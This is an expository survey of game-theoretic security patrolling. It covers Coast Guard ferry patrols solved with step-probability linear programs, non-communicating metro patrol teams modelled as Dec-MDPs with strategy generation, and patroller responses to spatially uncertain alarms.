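Without a speed limit, one boat has $N^M$ routes. Five positions and seven time points give 78,125 routes, and 13 time points give more than 1.2 billion. To avoid listing them, Fang and colleagues adapt a method from *TRUSTS* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) for scheduling ticket inspections on the Los Angeles Metro. The unknowns are the probabilities $f(i,j,k)$ that the boat is at position i at time k and at position j at time k + 1. There are only (M − 1)N² of these, or 150 for seven time points and 300 for 13.

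The step probabilities have to fit together like a flow of water through the grid. If $p(i,k)$ is the chance that the boat is at position i at time k, then

$$p(i,k)=\sum_j f(j,i,k-1)=\sum_j f(i,j,k),\qquad \sum_i p(i,k)=1$$

The first condition makes the probability of arriving at a position equal to the probability of leaving it, except at the first and last time points, where only one of the two exists. The second makes the total probability at each time point equal to one. Any move that would break the speed limit has probability zero.

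For attacks at the time points, let $I(q,k)$ be the positions within range of ferry q at time k. The defender's linear program is then:

$$\text{minimise } z\quad\text{subject to}\quad z\ \ge\ \Bigl(1-C_1\sum_{i\in I(q,k)}p(i,k)\Bigr)\,U_q(k)\quad\text{for every } q \text{ and } k$$

The value z is the most the intruder can expect to gain. Unlike the program for patrolling robots, this one contains no products of unknowns, because only the boat's position at one moment matters and the step probabilities determine how likely each position is. The program can therefore leave out whole routes without worsening the defender's result.

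### Attacks between time points

A strategy that is safe at every time point can still be weak between time points. In one example with a single boat, a ferry's value falls from 2 to 1 during one step, and the boat stops an attack with probability 0.8 if it is in range. The intruder's expected gain is 1.20 at the start of the step and 1.00 at the end, but it reaches 1.70 partway through, when the boat is out of range whichever of its three possible moves it makes.

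Fang and colleagues deal with this by listing every moment when a possible move would bring a boat into or out of range of a ferry. Between neighbouring moments, the chance of protection is constant and the ferry's value changes linearly. Within each interval, the intruder's best opportunity is therefore at one end, and one extra constraint covers it. The list depends only on the grid, the ferry schedules, and the boats' range and speed, so the program remains linear.

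In a test with two boats, three ferries and a 30-minute patrol, the program that ignored these intervals calculated that the intruder could get at most 3.50, but the intruder could get 4.99 by attacking between time points. The full program reduced this to 3.82.

### From step probabilities to routes

A crew still needs a route. Suppose a boat can be at terminal A or B at three time points. At the first and third, it is at A with probability 0.6 and at B with probability 0.4. At the second, it is always at A. Fang and colleagues give two ways to randomly select the boat's route.

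One way to turn the step probabilities into a patrol is to draw each move when the boat reaches point i, going to j with probability $f(i,j,k)/p(i,k)$. The other is to split the flow into whole routes in advance. The algorithm takes the move with the smallest remaining probability, finds a route that uses it, gives the route that probability, and subtracts it from every move on the route. It repeats this until no probability is left.

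| Route | Probability if drawn move by move | Probability if split in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| A, A, B | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| B, A, A | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| B, A, B | 0.16 | 0 |

Both columns give the same step probabilities, so they protect equally well against an instantaneous attack. Drawing move by move makes the boat harder to predict, but it can produce a huge number of routes, about 45 billion in a test with one boat on a two-dimensional map. Splitting never produces more routes than there are possible moves on the grid, so it is practical to give crews a list.

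The linear program minimises only the intruder's best opportunity, so its solution may use the boats poorly at other moments. Fang and colleagues therefore adjust the finished routes, replacing one position at a time with another that protects every ferry at least as well at every moment. In the two-boat test, this lowered the intruder's expected gain, averaged over all ferries and times, from 3.40 to 2.88. The maximum expected gain stayed at 3.82.

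### Several boats

With two boats, each boat's own step probabilities no longer determine how well a ferry is protected. Suppose one ferry waits at each terminal, and each boat goes to A or B with equal probability. In the tests, one boat in range stops an attack with probability 0.8, and two boats always stop it. An attack then fails with probability 0.8 if the boats always go to different terminals, 0.65 if they choose independently, and 0.5 if they always go to the same terminal, even though each boat's step probabilities are the same in all three cases.

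The program therefore needs joint step probabilities. For two boats, $f(i_1,j_1,i_2,j_2,k)$ is the chance that the first moves from $i_1$ to $j_1$ while the second moves from $i_2$ to $j_2$. The flow conditions apply to configurations instead of single positions. For W boats, there are $(M-1)N^{2W}$ joint step probabilities. The table shows the counts for five positions and seven time points, without a speed limit.

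| Boats | Joint routes | Joint step probabilities | Separate step probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,125 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 6.1 billion | 3,750 | 300 |
| 3 | 4.8 × 10¹⁴ | 93,750 | 450 |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2,343,750 | 600 |

Doubling the patrol from six steps to twelve doubles the number of joint step probabilities but multiplies the number of one boat's routes by 15,625. Each extra boat multiplies the number of joint step probabilities by 25.

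Fang and colleagues tested teams of different sizes on two grids, with 20 random sets of ferry values. On the coarser grid, with three positions and a time point every ten minutes, they solved the game for up to four boats. On the finer grid, the one in the table, they solved it for only up to three, because the program for four ran out of memory. (They count 2,734,375 variables for it because they multiply by M instead of M − 1.) The finer grid lowered the intruder's average gain against one boat from 4.81 to 4.13.

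The four-boat program was larger than necessary. The speed limit rules out 6 of the 25 moves, and joint moves that differ only in the boats' labels can be merged. These two reductions leave 43,890 variables, by a new calculation. But a fifth boat would multiply that number by 4.6, and four boats would still need about four million variables on the two-boat test's grid of 11 positions and 16 time points.

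Fang and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. The first gave each boat its own step probabilities, so that the boats moved independently, but chose all the probabilities together. This left fewer unknowns, but the program had to multiply them. With two boats and attacks considered only at time points, the solver took 55 minutes to reach a strategy that held the intruder to 4.05, while the joint linear program took eight seconds to reach the optimum of 3.50. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from independence and how much from the solver stopping at a poor strategy.

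The second shortcut was to plan the boats one at a time, like the agencies that commit in turn. If a single boat in range always stops an attack, two boats can fully protect two ferries waiting at opposite terminals by guarding one each. But if the boats are planned one at a time, each goes to each terminal with probability 1/2, so each ferry is unguarded with probability 1/4.

### Use by the Coast Guard

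Fang and colleagues report that the US Coast Guard has used the method since April 2013, and they give the Staten Island Ferry in New York as an example. The ferry carries 60,000 passengers a day, according to *Solving Zero-Sum Security Games in Discretized Spatio-Temporal Domains* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2014). Planners previously drew up the patrols by hand.

The evidence that the new patrols are better comes from simulation. Fang and colleagues compared the patrols with a strategy they had seen in practice, in which the boats pick one of three ferries at random and stay alongside it. On each of the four grids they tried, the full program did better on average over 20 random sets of ferry values. The version that ignored attacks between time points sometimes did worse than the simple escort.

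They consider the method adequate for New York, which has about three or four boats, but in their tests it handled four boats only on the coarsest grid.

### When protection adds up

Separate step probabilities are enough if each boat adds the same amount of protection, however many others are there. Suppose that one boat stops an attack with probability 0.5 and two boats always stop it. In the example with two terminals, an attack then fails with probability 0.5 whether the boats go to different terminals, draw separately or stay together. In general, if $C_G = G\,C_1$ for any number G of boats in range, the chance of stopping an attack is

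$$C_1\times(\text{expected number of boats in range})$$

The expected number of boats in range is the sum of each boat's probability of being in range, so coordinating the boats does not change it. If the boats are identical, a single set of step probabilities can describe the whole team, with a total flow of W instead of one. The program then has (M − 1)N² variables, regardless of the number of boats. Since no probability can exceed one, protection can add up like this only while G is at most $1/C_1$.

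Jiang, Yin and colleagues (2013), in *Game-theoretic Randomization for Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, state the condition more generally. They call payoffs *separable* if, for each adversary action, the total payoff is the sum of contributions from each unit's individual moves. They prove that separate Markov strategies are then optimal, even if random delays interrupt the patrols. Otherwise, their program has to combine the units' positions and moves, so it grows exponentially with the number of units.

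Ticket inspection comes close to meeting the condition. Two inspectors on one train can check different carriages, so Yin and colleagues add up the shares of passengers that the inspectors check, up to a limit of 100 per cent. But their linear program applies the limit to the average over all days, not to each day. If the inspectors have time to check 150 per cent of the passengers on half the days and 50 per cent on the rest, they check 75 per cent on average, but the program counts 100. The program therefore gives only an upper bound on revenue.

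On four Los Angeles lines, the separate strategies of Jiang, Yin and colleagues earned more than 99 per cent of a bound of this kind, which no joint strategy can exceed. Restricting the patrols to separate strategies probably mattered little because the fine was $100 and a ticket cost $1.50, so even a 1.5 per cent chance of inspection made a ticket worth buying.

### When it does not

Adding up probabilities gives the expected number of visits to a place. If one visit is as good as several, the defender needs to know the chance of at least one visit, which is lower than the expected number whenever visits coincide. Sless and colleagues give this as one reason they could not use step probabilities for robots on a fence, where two robots in one segment protect it no better than one.

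Their other reason is that an attack on the fence takes several steps. This causes the same problem even with a single patroller, because the patroller can visit the attacked place twice during one attack. In the example with three time points, suppose an attack at B lasts from the first time point to the last. The boat is at B with probability 0.4 at the first time point and 0.4 at the third, which adds up to 0.8. If the defender splits the flow in advance, no route visits B twice, and the boat catches the intruder with probability 0.8. If the defender draws the route move by move, some routes visit B twice, and the probability is only 0.64. The step probabilities are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine how likely the boat is to catch the intruder.

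### Boats that never cross

Boats on a line can avoid most of the growth with team size even if extra boats guarding the same ferry add no protection. Xu and colleagues first consider boats with such a short range that no ferry is within reach of two positions at once. An ordinary flow would count the protection at a position twice if two boats were there. However, they prove that for any set of weights on the ferries and times, some best plan has routes that never cross or touch. The solver can therefore limit the expected number of boats at each position to one. A standard property of network flows then lets the defender split the result into joint plans in which no two boats share a position. The defender must still draw the boats' routes together, but the number of unknowns does not depend on the size of the team.

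When all ferries are equally valuable at all times, the defender can plan routes for K₀ boats, the smallest number that could protect every ferry all the time. A smaller team of K boats then follows K of those routes, picked at random each day, and protects each ferry with probability K/K₀. For the general case, Xu and colleagues used strategy generation with approximate best responses, and ran it with up to eight boats.

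*A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Spatio-Temporal Security Games* (Behnezhad, Derakhshan and colleagues, 2017) solves the general case on a line exactly. If the routes of two identical boats cross, the boats can swap the rest of their routes and still protect the same ferries at every time point. The boats can therefore stay in order along the line. A ferry is unprotected only if it is out of range of the nearest boat on each side, so the program needs joint probabilities only for the positions of neighbouring boats, not for the positions of all the boats at once.

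Separate constraints ensure that the boats can get from one time point to the next. For any stretch of the line, the chance that a given boat is there must not exceed the chance that it is somewhere reachable from that stretch one step later. Behnezhad and colleagues prove that these constraints are enough to build a full joint strategy. With five positions and seven time points, four boats require at most about 385 variables. In this game, attacks happen only at time points and a single boat in range always stops them, so it differs slightly from the game that Fang and colleagues solved.

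The method depends on the boats being free to swap routes. If they can change speed only gradually, two boats that meet at different speeds may be unable to continue on each other's routes, and Behnezhad and colleagues cite proofs that the problem is then NP-hard. Behnezhad and colleagues also left the two-dimensional case of open water unsolved, where the boats have no natural order from first to last. The program of Fang and colleagues works in two dimensions, but its size still grows exponentially with the number of boats.

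## Patrol teams on a metro line that cannot talk to each other

The ferry method assumes that boats keep to their schedules, but patrollers on a metro often can't. An officer who stops to question someone may miss a train, and the others may not find out, because radios often don't work underground or are kept off to hide the patrollers' positions. Joint step probabilities let one patroller's next move depend on where the others are, so a team that can't communicate can't use these probabilities. *Unleashing Dec-MDPs in Security Games* (Shieh, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) presents a method for such teams, and *An extended study on addressing defender teamwork while accounting for uncertainty* (Shieh, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) adds faster versions and more tests.

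### The game

The intruder attacks one station at one time step. As in the harbour game, it knows the defender's probabilities but not the plan drawn for the day. A single patroller at the station stops the attack with probability x, and k patrollers stop it with probability

$$1-(1-x)^k$$

If each patroller stops an attack with probability x = 0.6, independently of the others, two patrollers stop 84 per cent of attacks and three stop 94 per cent.

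Each time a patroller tries to travel, there is a small chance that it stays at the same station for that time step. The payoffs depend on both the station and the time, since an attack at rush hour does more harm. One side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

### A team policy as one plan

A Markov decision process describes a decision-maker who sees the current state, chooses an action, and moves to a new state with known probabilities, collecting rewards. In a decentralised Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, a team shares one reward, but each member sees only its own part of the state and chooses its own action. Here, each patroller knows the time and its own station. Their combined observations would give the full state, but no patroller has them all.

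A patroller's policy lists its next move for every station and time, including those it reaches only after a delay. A team policy contains one such list for each patroller and counts as a single plan in the game. The defender draws a team policy at random before the shift and gives each patroller its part. The strategy is joint, but once the shift begins, each patroller reacts only to its own delays.

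With N stations, T time steps and R patrollers, a team has (NT)^R joint states, which are the combinations of station and time that the patrollers can be in. For eight stations, eight steps and four patrollers, that is about 17 million. Shieh and colleagues give (NT)^R as the approximate number of team policies, but a policy chooses a move in every state, so there are far more policies than states. One patroller with three options in each of its 64 states has 3^64 policies, about 3 × 10^30, although many of them differ only in states that it never reaches.

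### Strategy generation

A team policy affects the game only through how well it protects each station at each time. Let b stand for a station and time, and let $P^j_b$ be the chance that team policy j stops an attack there. If the defender uses policy j with probability $q_j$, and $c_b$ is the resulting protection at b, the best strategy that makes attack a the intruder's best response solves

$$\text{maximise } U_{\text{def}}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_{\text{int}}(a)\ge U_{\text{int}}(b)\ \text{ and }\ c_b\le\sum_j q_j P^j_b\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_j q_j=1$$

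where $U_{\text{def}}$ and $U_{\text{int}}$ are the two sides' expected payoffs. As in the one-robot game, the defender solves one program for each possible attack and keeps the best result.

Each program has an unknown for every team policy, too many to write down, but almost all of them can be zero. With n targets, some optimal strategy uses at most n + 1 plans, as Xu (2016), in *The Mysteries of Security Games*, points out. With 64 combinations of station and time, 65 team policies are enough. Strategy generation (also called column generation) looks for a suitable few:

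1. Solve the linear program using only a handful of team policies.
2. Read off its dual prices. The price $y_b$ is the rate at which the defender's payoff would rise with extra protection at b. Another price, z, is what the policies now in use earn at these prices.
3. Search for the team policy that earns the most at these prices, which means the largest $\sum_b y_b P_b$.
4. If it earns more than z, add it to the program and go back to step 1. If not, stop.

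If the search in step 3 is exact, the final strategy is optimal for that program, because no omitted policy could improve it. In a strictly opposed game, an exact search also bounds how far the current strategy is from the optimum. The current strategy's value is a lower bound on the optimum, and the value the best policy would achieve against the intruder's current mix of attacks is an upper bound. *The Price of Covertness* (2026) uses such bounds to certify the routes of a vehicle trying to get past a defender's sensors.

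### Two patrollers on three stations

This example is a new calculation. It uses x = 0.6 and a 10 per cent chance of delay, two figures that Shieh and colleagues use in their illustrations. Stations A, B and C lie on a line. One patroller starts at A and the other at C, and each can stay or travel to B. The intruder attacks one step later. The defender gets 1 if it stops the attack and 0 otherwise, and the intruder gets the reverse.

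A patroller that sets off for B arrives with probability 0.9, so it protects B with probability 0.54 and its own station with probability 0.06. If both patrollers set off for B, they protect it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.54)², or about 0.788.

| Team policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only the first travels | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Only the second travels | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
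| Both travel | 0.06 | 0.788 | 0.06 |

Suppose the program starts with the two policies in which one patroller travels. Its best option is to use them equally often, which protects B with probability 0.54 but A and C with only 0.33. More protection at B would not help, so the program assigns weights of 1/2 to A, 0 to B and 1/2 to C. With these weights, the policy in which both patrollers stay gives a weighted average protection of 0.6, which is more than 0.33, so the program adds it.

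The new solution has both patrollers stay 26 per cent of the time and uses each of the other two policies 37 per cent of the time. Every station now has protection 0.4, and every price is 1/3. At these prices, the three policies in use earn 0.4 each and the policy in which both travel earns only 0.303, so the search stops with 0.4 as the optimum. The lower and upper bounds, which were 0.33 and 0.6 in the first round, are now both 0.4.

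If the patrollers drew their policies independently, the best guarantee would be 0.385, so the shared draw adds little here. Ignoring delays lowers the guarantee more than drawing independently does. A defender who assumed that trains were never missed would use the first three policies equally often and expect protection of 0.4 everywhere, but B would get 0.36.

### Why the search is hard

The example has four team policies to compare, but a real metro has far too many. When the weights $y_b$ are fixed, step 3 no longer involves the intruder and becomes a Dec-MDP in which the team's reward for each $b$ is $y_b$ times the protection it gives $b$.

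*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that Dec-MDPs with three or more members are in general NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them all. The metro problem is easier because one patroller's movements don't affect another's. A patroller learns nothing about the others from its own journey, so its policy needs to depend only on its station and the time, which makes the policy short enough to write down and check. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that such Dec-MDPs are NP-complete, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) still gives that classification.

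Delays are part of the difficulty. If the patrollers were identical and always on time, a standard network-flow algorithm could find the best team policy quickly. Xu describes this method for patrollers who fully protect each place they visit. It also works for the metro's effectiveness formula, where the first patroller at b earns $y_b x$, the second $y_b x(1-x)$, and so on, because network-flow algorithms can handle rewards that shrink in this way. The method fails with delays because the expected number of patrollers at a station no longer determines how often they overlap.

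Xu proves that, for any fixed set of defender plans, the game can be solved in polynomial time for all payoffs exactly when the defender's best response can be found in polynomial time for all target weights. Avoiding the search for best responses therefore can't make the problem fundamentally easier. The equivalence holds for strictly opposed games and for leader-follower equilibria in general.

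One half of the proof uses the same idea as strategy generation, that a method for finding best responses is enough to solve the linear program. The other half goes in the opposite direction, from solving games to finding best responses. Suppose the defender wants to know whether it can protect each target i with probability at least $c_i$. It can set up a strictly opposed game in which stopping an attack on i is worth $1/c_i$ and failing is worth 0. The defender can guarantee a payoff of 1 in this game exactly when it can protect every target at the required level. An algorithm that solves every such game can therefore test which levels of protection are possible, and a classical result in optimisation converts that test into a method for finding best responses.

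The theorem covers all possible payoffs together, so a game with particular payoffs can still be easy to solve. In Xu's example, the targets are the links between every pair of points on a map, and a guard at a point protects every link that ends there. If all the links are worth the same, the defender can choose the guards' points at random, but finding the best response is still NP-hard because the weights in that problem can differ from link to link. Xu's model assumes that one guard protects a target completely, but he says extending it to imperfect protection is straightforward.

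### Planning one patroller at a time

Shieh and colleagues approximate the search by planning the patrollers in turn, like the harbour agencies that commit one after another. Each patroller earns only what it adds to the protection from those already planned. If an earlier patroller i is at b with probability $p_i$, patroller r's reward for being at b is

$$y_b\,x\prod_{i<r}(1-x\,p_i)$$

With these rewards, each patroller's problem is an ordinary single-agent Markov decision process, which a computer can solve quickly by working backwards from the last time step.

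As in the harbour, the result can be poor because the first patroller ignores those still to come. In the three-station example without delays, suppose the prices are 0.49 for A, 0.51 for B and 0 for C. The first patroller goes to B because it is worth slightly more than A. The second can then do no better than join it, and together they earn 0.84 × 0.51, or 0.43. If the first had stayed at A and left B to the second, they would have earned 0.60.

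Kumar, Varakantham and Kumar (2017) prove in *Decentralized Planning in Stochastic Environments with Submodular Rewards* that, for this kind of reward, the method never loses more than half of what the best possible team would earn. If the members of the best team are added one by one to the team the method chose, each newcomer adds no more than its counterpart added when the method planned it, because the method could have chosen the newcomer's policy then, when there were fewer patrollers to overlap with. Together, the newcomers add at most what the chosen team already earns, so the enlarged team earns at most twice as much as the chosen team. The best team alone earns no more than the enlarged team, so the chosen team earns at least half as much as the best team.

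Once a team policy is known, the same reasoning gives a tighter bound by adding up the contribution of the best extra policy for each patroller. With this bound, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee up to about 90 per cent of the optimum in tests with 10 to 20 stations and 10 to 60 patrollers. The largest case took 12,000 seconds. They also tried a linear approximation that assumes each place has its expected number of patrollers. It took a few seconds, and its guarantees were 3 to 9 per cent lower.

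### What the heuristic gives up

The main drawback of the heuristic is that strategy generation may stop too early, because the search can miss an improving policy. When it stops, the defender has a usable strategy but no proof that it is close to the best.

The heuristic's guarantee of one half applies to a single search with fixed weights, but in simple games it extends to the whole strategy. If stopping an attack is worth 1 to the defender and failing is worth 0, the current strategy has some value v. When the heuristic finds no team policy that scores more than v, the best policy scores at most 2v under those weights. No strategy can be worth more than that, so the current one has at least half the optimal value. Similarly, if the last search were guaranteed to come within 10 per cent of the best, the strategy would also be within 10 per cent of the best. The argument holds only if the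 defender continues until the heuristic finds no more improvements.

A better search for team policies doesn't necessarily give the defender a better strategy. Shieh and colleagues tried repeatedly replanning each patroller around all the others until nothing changed. In the example with prices 0.49 and 0.51, this sends the first patroller back to A and finds the best policy. It also found better team policies in their tests. In a first trial of the whole method, the defender's average payoff was 0.861 with repeated planning and 0.849 without. In larger tests, repeated planning didn't significantly improve payoff or running time. They suggest that the final strategy mixes many team policies, and that later policies make up for the weaknesses of early ones.

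### Sizes and running times

The standard test had eight stations, four patrollers and eight ten-minute steps, with payoffs drawn at random between −10 and 10. The maps were lines of five stations with extra links between them.

General Dec-MDP solvers could not complete even one search at this size. Two of the three that Shieh and colleagues tried ran out of memory with more than two stations, and the third ran out with more than four. With four stations, the third solver took over six minutes, while the one-at-a-time method took less than ten seconds.

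The method needs many searches because it solves a separate linear program for each station and time. Shieh and colleagues made it about ten times faster by reusing the team policies found for one program in the next. Limiting the number of new policies per program saved more time but gave worse strategies, because the early programs had few policies available. They recovered most of the lost quality by starting with the attacks that the intruder finds least attractive, so that the programs most likely to matter came last and had the most policies. Together these changes made the method about 30 times faster and reduced the defender's payoff by less than 3 per cent compared with the slower version of the same heuristic. Nobody could compute the optimum, so the loss relative to it is unknown. The faster method handled 35 stations, or more than ten patrollers on the standard map.

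The algorithm slowed sharply as teams grew. Solving the linear program took about 7 milliseconds regardless of team size, but the average search took 26 milliseconds with 8 patrollers, 101 with 12 and 1,230 with 16. The complete computation for 16 patrollers took over 50 minutes. Shieh and colleagues traced the slowdown partly to calculating overlaps, which requires checking every group of patrollers that might be at a station together. With 16 patrollers, there can be 65,535 such groups for a single station and time. Ignoring groups of more than four cut the running time to under 20 minutes with little loss, but ignoring groups of more than three lowered the payoff for teams of 14 or 16.

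Because the patrollers' delays are independent, the program could have multiplied their chances of failing to stop the attack instead of listing the groups, as the program for two independent robots does. For 16 patrollers, this takes about 16 multiplications and is exact. It also removes the need to simulate the patrols tens of thousands of times, as Kumar and colleagues did to estimate the same overlaps. Planning the patrollers one at a time should therefore scale to much larger teams than these running times suggest.

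### Alerts that reach the whole team

Patrollers underground can still receive one kind of message, an alert sent to everyone over a special channel when there is a bomb threat or similar emergency. A patroller chosen in advance for that type of event then leaves the patrol to deal with it. Shieh and colleagues include the alert in the state that every patroller sees, so each policy has separate instructions for before and after an alert. This lets the remaining patrollers cover for the missing one together without talking.

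In the tests, an event had a 5 per cent chance of occurring at each step and occurred in about one shift in three. On maps with 8, 12 and 16 stations, strategies that planned for alerts gave the defender a higher payoff than strategies that ignored them.

The number of cases to plan for grows quickly if several patrollers may leave at different times. In *Decentralized Planning for Non-Dedicated Agent Teams with Submodular Rewards in Uncertain Environments* (2018), Agrawal, Varakantham and Yeoh criticised the 2014 approach as exhaustive and unable to scale. They considered replanning for the remaining team after each departure, but this took between 15 seconds and 28 minutes.

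Their alternative is to prepare several team policies in advance, planning the patrollers in a different random order each time. Each patroller's policy accounts only for the patrollers planned before it. If the patroller who leaves was planned last in one of these orders, the others' policies don't depend on it, and they can switch to that team policy at once. Choosing among the prepared policies took milliseconds and protected the stations almost as well as replanning, while keeping the old policies did clearly worse. Agrawal and colleagues gave the stations fixed values and did not model an intruder who responds to the strategy, so their results concern the team policy and not the whole game.

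### Delays and wrong estimates of them

Shieh and colleagues also compared their strategies, which planned for delays, with ones that assumed no delays. When the true chance of delay was 5 per cent, their strategies did much better. But the comparison put the others at a disadvantage, because a patroller whose policy didn't allow for delays stopped patrolling for the rest of the shift after the first one, whereas a real officer would probably take the next train.

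A more realistic problem is that the defender plans for delays but misjudges how often they happen. The usual policy always makes the move with the highest expected reward. Shieh and colleagues compared it with a *soft-max* policy, which chooses each move with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its expected reward. If two moves have expected rewards of 5 and 4, the soft-max policy makes the first 73 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. If the estimates are wrong and the second move is better, the soft-max policy still makes it sometimes, whereas the usual policy never does.

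Shieh and colleagues found that when the defender planned for a 5 per cent chance of delay but the true chance was 10 per cent, the usual policies lost more than 30 per cent of their payoff and the soft-max policies lost less than 10 per cent. These percentages are hard to interpret because the average payoffs were negative and the zero point is arbitrary. The extended study gives the drops in payoff for strictly opposed games, which were 1.5 for the usual policies and 0.6 for soft-max. It describes the first drop as 50 per cent larger than the second, but it is two and a half times as large.

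When the estimate was right, soft-max did worse than the usual policies. How much it randomises also depends on the units of the rewards. If the two moves were worth 50 and 40 instead of 5 and 4, soft-max would almost never choose the second, so it would offer little protection against a wrong estimate.

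## Teams answering an alarm that does not say where the attack is

In the games described so far, the defender learns of an attack only when a patroller finds the intruder. Sensors can give an earlier warning, but those that watch a wide area often can't show exactly where the attack is. In *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals*, Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti (2015) worked out how a single patroller should respond to such alarms. Their example is a drone that spots a pickup truck in a wildlife reserve but can't show where the poachers are heading. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) extended the game to teams in *Coordinating Multiple Defensive Resources in Patrolling Games with Alarm Systems*.

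### The game

The intruder sees where the patrollers are and attacks one target t, which has a value π(t) between 0 and 1. The alarm system then gives a signal s with a known probability p(s | t). The patrollers hear it at once and have the penetration time d(t) to reach the target. The defender gets 1 if a patroller arrives in time and 1 − π(t) otherwise, and the intruder gets 1 minus the defender's payoff. Every attack sets off the alarm and nothing else does, so the defender is uncertain only about which target is under attack.

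This example is a new calculation. Five doors, A to E, each have value 1, and an attack takes one step. Patroller 1 waits one step from A, B and C, and patroller 2 waits one step from C, D and E. If the alarm sounds the same for every door, the patrollers can guarantee at most a 40 per cent chance of stopping an attack, because between them they can reach only two of the five doors in time. Two signals, one for A, B and C and one for D and E, raise this to 50 per cent. On the first signal, patroller 2 goes to C and patroller 1 picks A or B at random. On the second, patroller 2 picks D or E at random. An alarm that identified the door would let them stop every attack.

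### Why the patrollers wait at fixed posts

With a reliable alarm, the patrollers gain nothing by moving before it sounds. The value of a configuration is the most the defender can guarantee if the alarm sounds while the patrollers are in it. If the patrollers move between configurations, the intruder watches them and attacks when they are in the worst one. The defender therefore does at least as well by finding the best configuration and staying in it.

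This splits the game into two parts. The defender works out how the patrollers should respond to each signal from any given set of posts, then chooses the posts whose best response has the highest value.

The argument depends on the intruder being able to see the patrollers. Suppose two targets are so far apart that one patroller can't protect both from the same post. If the intruder couldn't see the patroller, choosing a post at random each day would protect each target half the time.

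An attack that sets off no alarm will usually succeed against patrollers who are waiting for one. If 10 per cent of attacks go unnoticed, a team that would otherwise stop every attack stops only 90 per cent. Waiting can still be the best strategy, because patrollers who move around respond less well to the alarms that do sound. In a model of Expo 2015, the world's fair in Milan, Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti found that waiting remained optimal at error rates of up to 30 per cent. (Their introduction calls these errors false positives, but the analysis it describes concerns missed attacks.) Basilico and colleagues report that at higher rates of missed attacks, a patroller does better by circling among several targets until an alarm sounds. Finding the best strategy is then PSPACE-hard even for one patroller, which probably makes it harder than the NP-hard problems in earlier sections.

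### The smallest number of posts

A security authority usually requires every target to have some protection. Each target must then be close enough to a post for a patroller stationed there to reach it within the target's penetration time. Basilico and colleagues call a set of posts that achieves this a *covering placement*, and look for the smallest one.

If every place is a target with a penetration time of one, the task is to choose the fewest places such that every other place is next to one of them. This is dominating set, a standard hard problem in graph theory. The general task is a case of set cover, in which each possible post covers the targets within its reach and the aim is to cover every target with as few posts as possible. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the post that reaches the most uncovered targets. With n targets, it uses at most 1 + ln n times the minimum number of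 posts, or about 5.8 times for 120 targets. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

In practice the problem was much easier. On random maps with up to 500 targets, the greedy algorithm used on average less than 5 per cent more posts than necessary and took almost no time. An integer program found the exact minimum within an hour.

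On a tree, a map without loops, a polynomial-time algorithm finds the minimum. It works inwards from the ends of the branches and puts off each post until some target would otherwise be out of reach. Take a corridor of seven rooms, each with a penetration time of two. Starting from room 1, the algorithm can wait until room 3 before it needs a post, and that post covers rooms 1 to 5. Room 6 is too far away, so it needs a second post, which the algorithm can put off until room 7. (As printed, the algorithm stops without placing this last post, so it needs one extra step at the end.)

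Basilico and colleagues cut a ring at each link in turn, solve the resulting corridors and keep the best answer. Taking one shortest path from each target to its nearest post always leaves at least one link unused, and cutting the ring there does not worsen the answer.

A covering placement gives each target only some chance of protection. Two patrollers are enough to cover the five doors, but with an uninformative alarm they stop at most 40 per cent of attacks. Five patrollers could go to all five doors at once and stop every attack.

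### Routes that reach targets in time

When the alarm sounds, each patroller follows a *covering route*, a list of targets that it can visit in order, reaching each one before that target's penetration time runs out. All penetration times are counted from the alarm. Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether one patroller can reach a given set of targets in time. As in the one-robot game, the hard part is finding a route that visits every place exactly once.

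Finding the best response for one patroller takes polynomial time on lines and rings but is NP-hard on trees. The smallest number of posts on a tree is still easy to find, even though the best routes from those posts are not.

The defender needs only one of the routes that reach the same set of targets, and can ignore a route if another reaches all of its targets and more. With n targets, there can be on the order of n^n routes but at most 2^n sets of targets. The algorithm of Basilico, De Nittis and Gatti lists the sets that a patroller can reach, with one route for each, in about 2^n steps. The list is much smaller when penetration times are short, because few targets are within reach.

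### Joint response

If the patrollers have radios, a control room can choose all their routes together at random. The defender's mixed strategy is then a probability distribution over joint routes, each assigning one route to every patroller. Fifteen patrollers with 20 routes each have about 3 × 10¹⁹ joint routes. At least one optimal strategy uses no more joint routes than there are targets, so Basilico and colleagues find those routes by strategy generation, as Shieh and colleagues did for the metro.

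Each search looks for the best joint route against the intruder's current mixed strategy, which attacks target t with probability $q_t$. Let $R_i$ be patroller i's list of routes. The variable $x_{i,r}$ is 1 if patroller i takes route r and 0 otherwise, and $y_t$ is 1 if some patroller reaches t in time. The integer program is

$$\text{maximise } 1-\sum_t q_t\,\pi(t)\,(1-y_t)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad y_t\le\sum_i\ \sum_{r\in R_i:\,t\in r}x_{i,r}\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad \sum_{r\in R_i}x_{i,r}=1\ \text{ for every } i$$

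Under the first constraint, a target counts as protected only if at least one chosen route includes it. A second visit adds nothing because $y_t$ can't exceed 1. For the team of 15, the program has 300 route variables and one variable per target.

The program is compact but still NP-hard to solve. If all m patrollers have the same list of routes, deciding whether they can protect every target is again set cover, the problem of deciding whether m sets from a list can together cover every element.

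A search that runs in time polynomial in the length of the route lists can find a joint route that protects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the value the best one protects. The lists may be exponentially long, however. The guarantee holds because an extra route never reduces the protected value, and adds less when other routes already reach the same targets. The same number appears in the limit on the harbour agencies' loss from separate draws, but here it limits the loss from using a fast search instead of an exact one.

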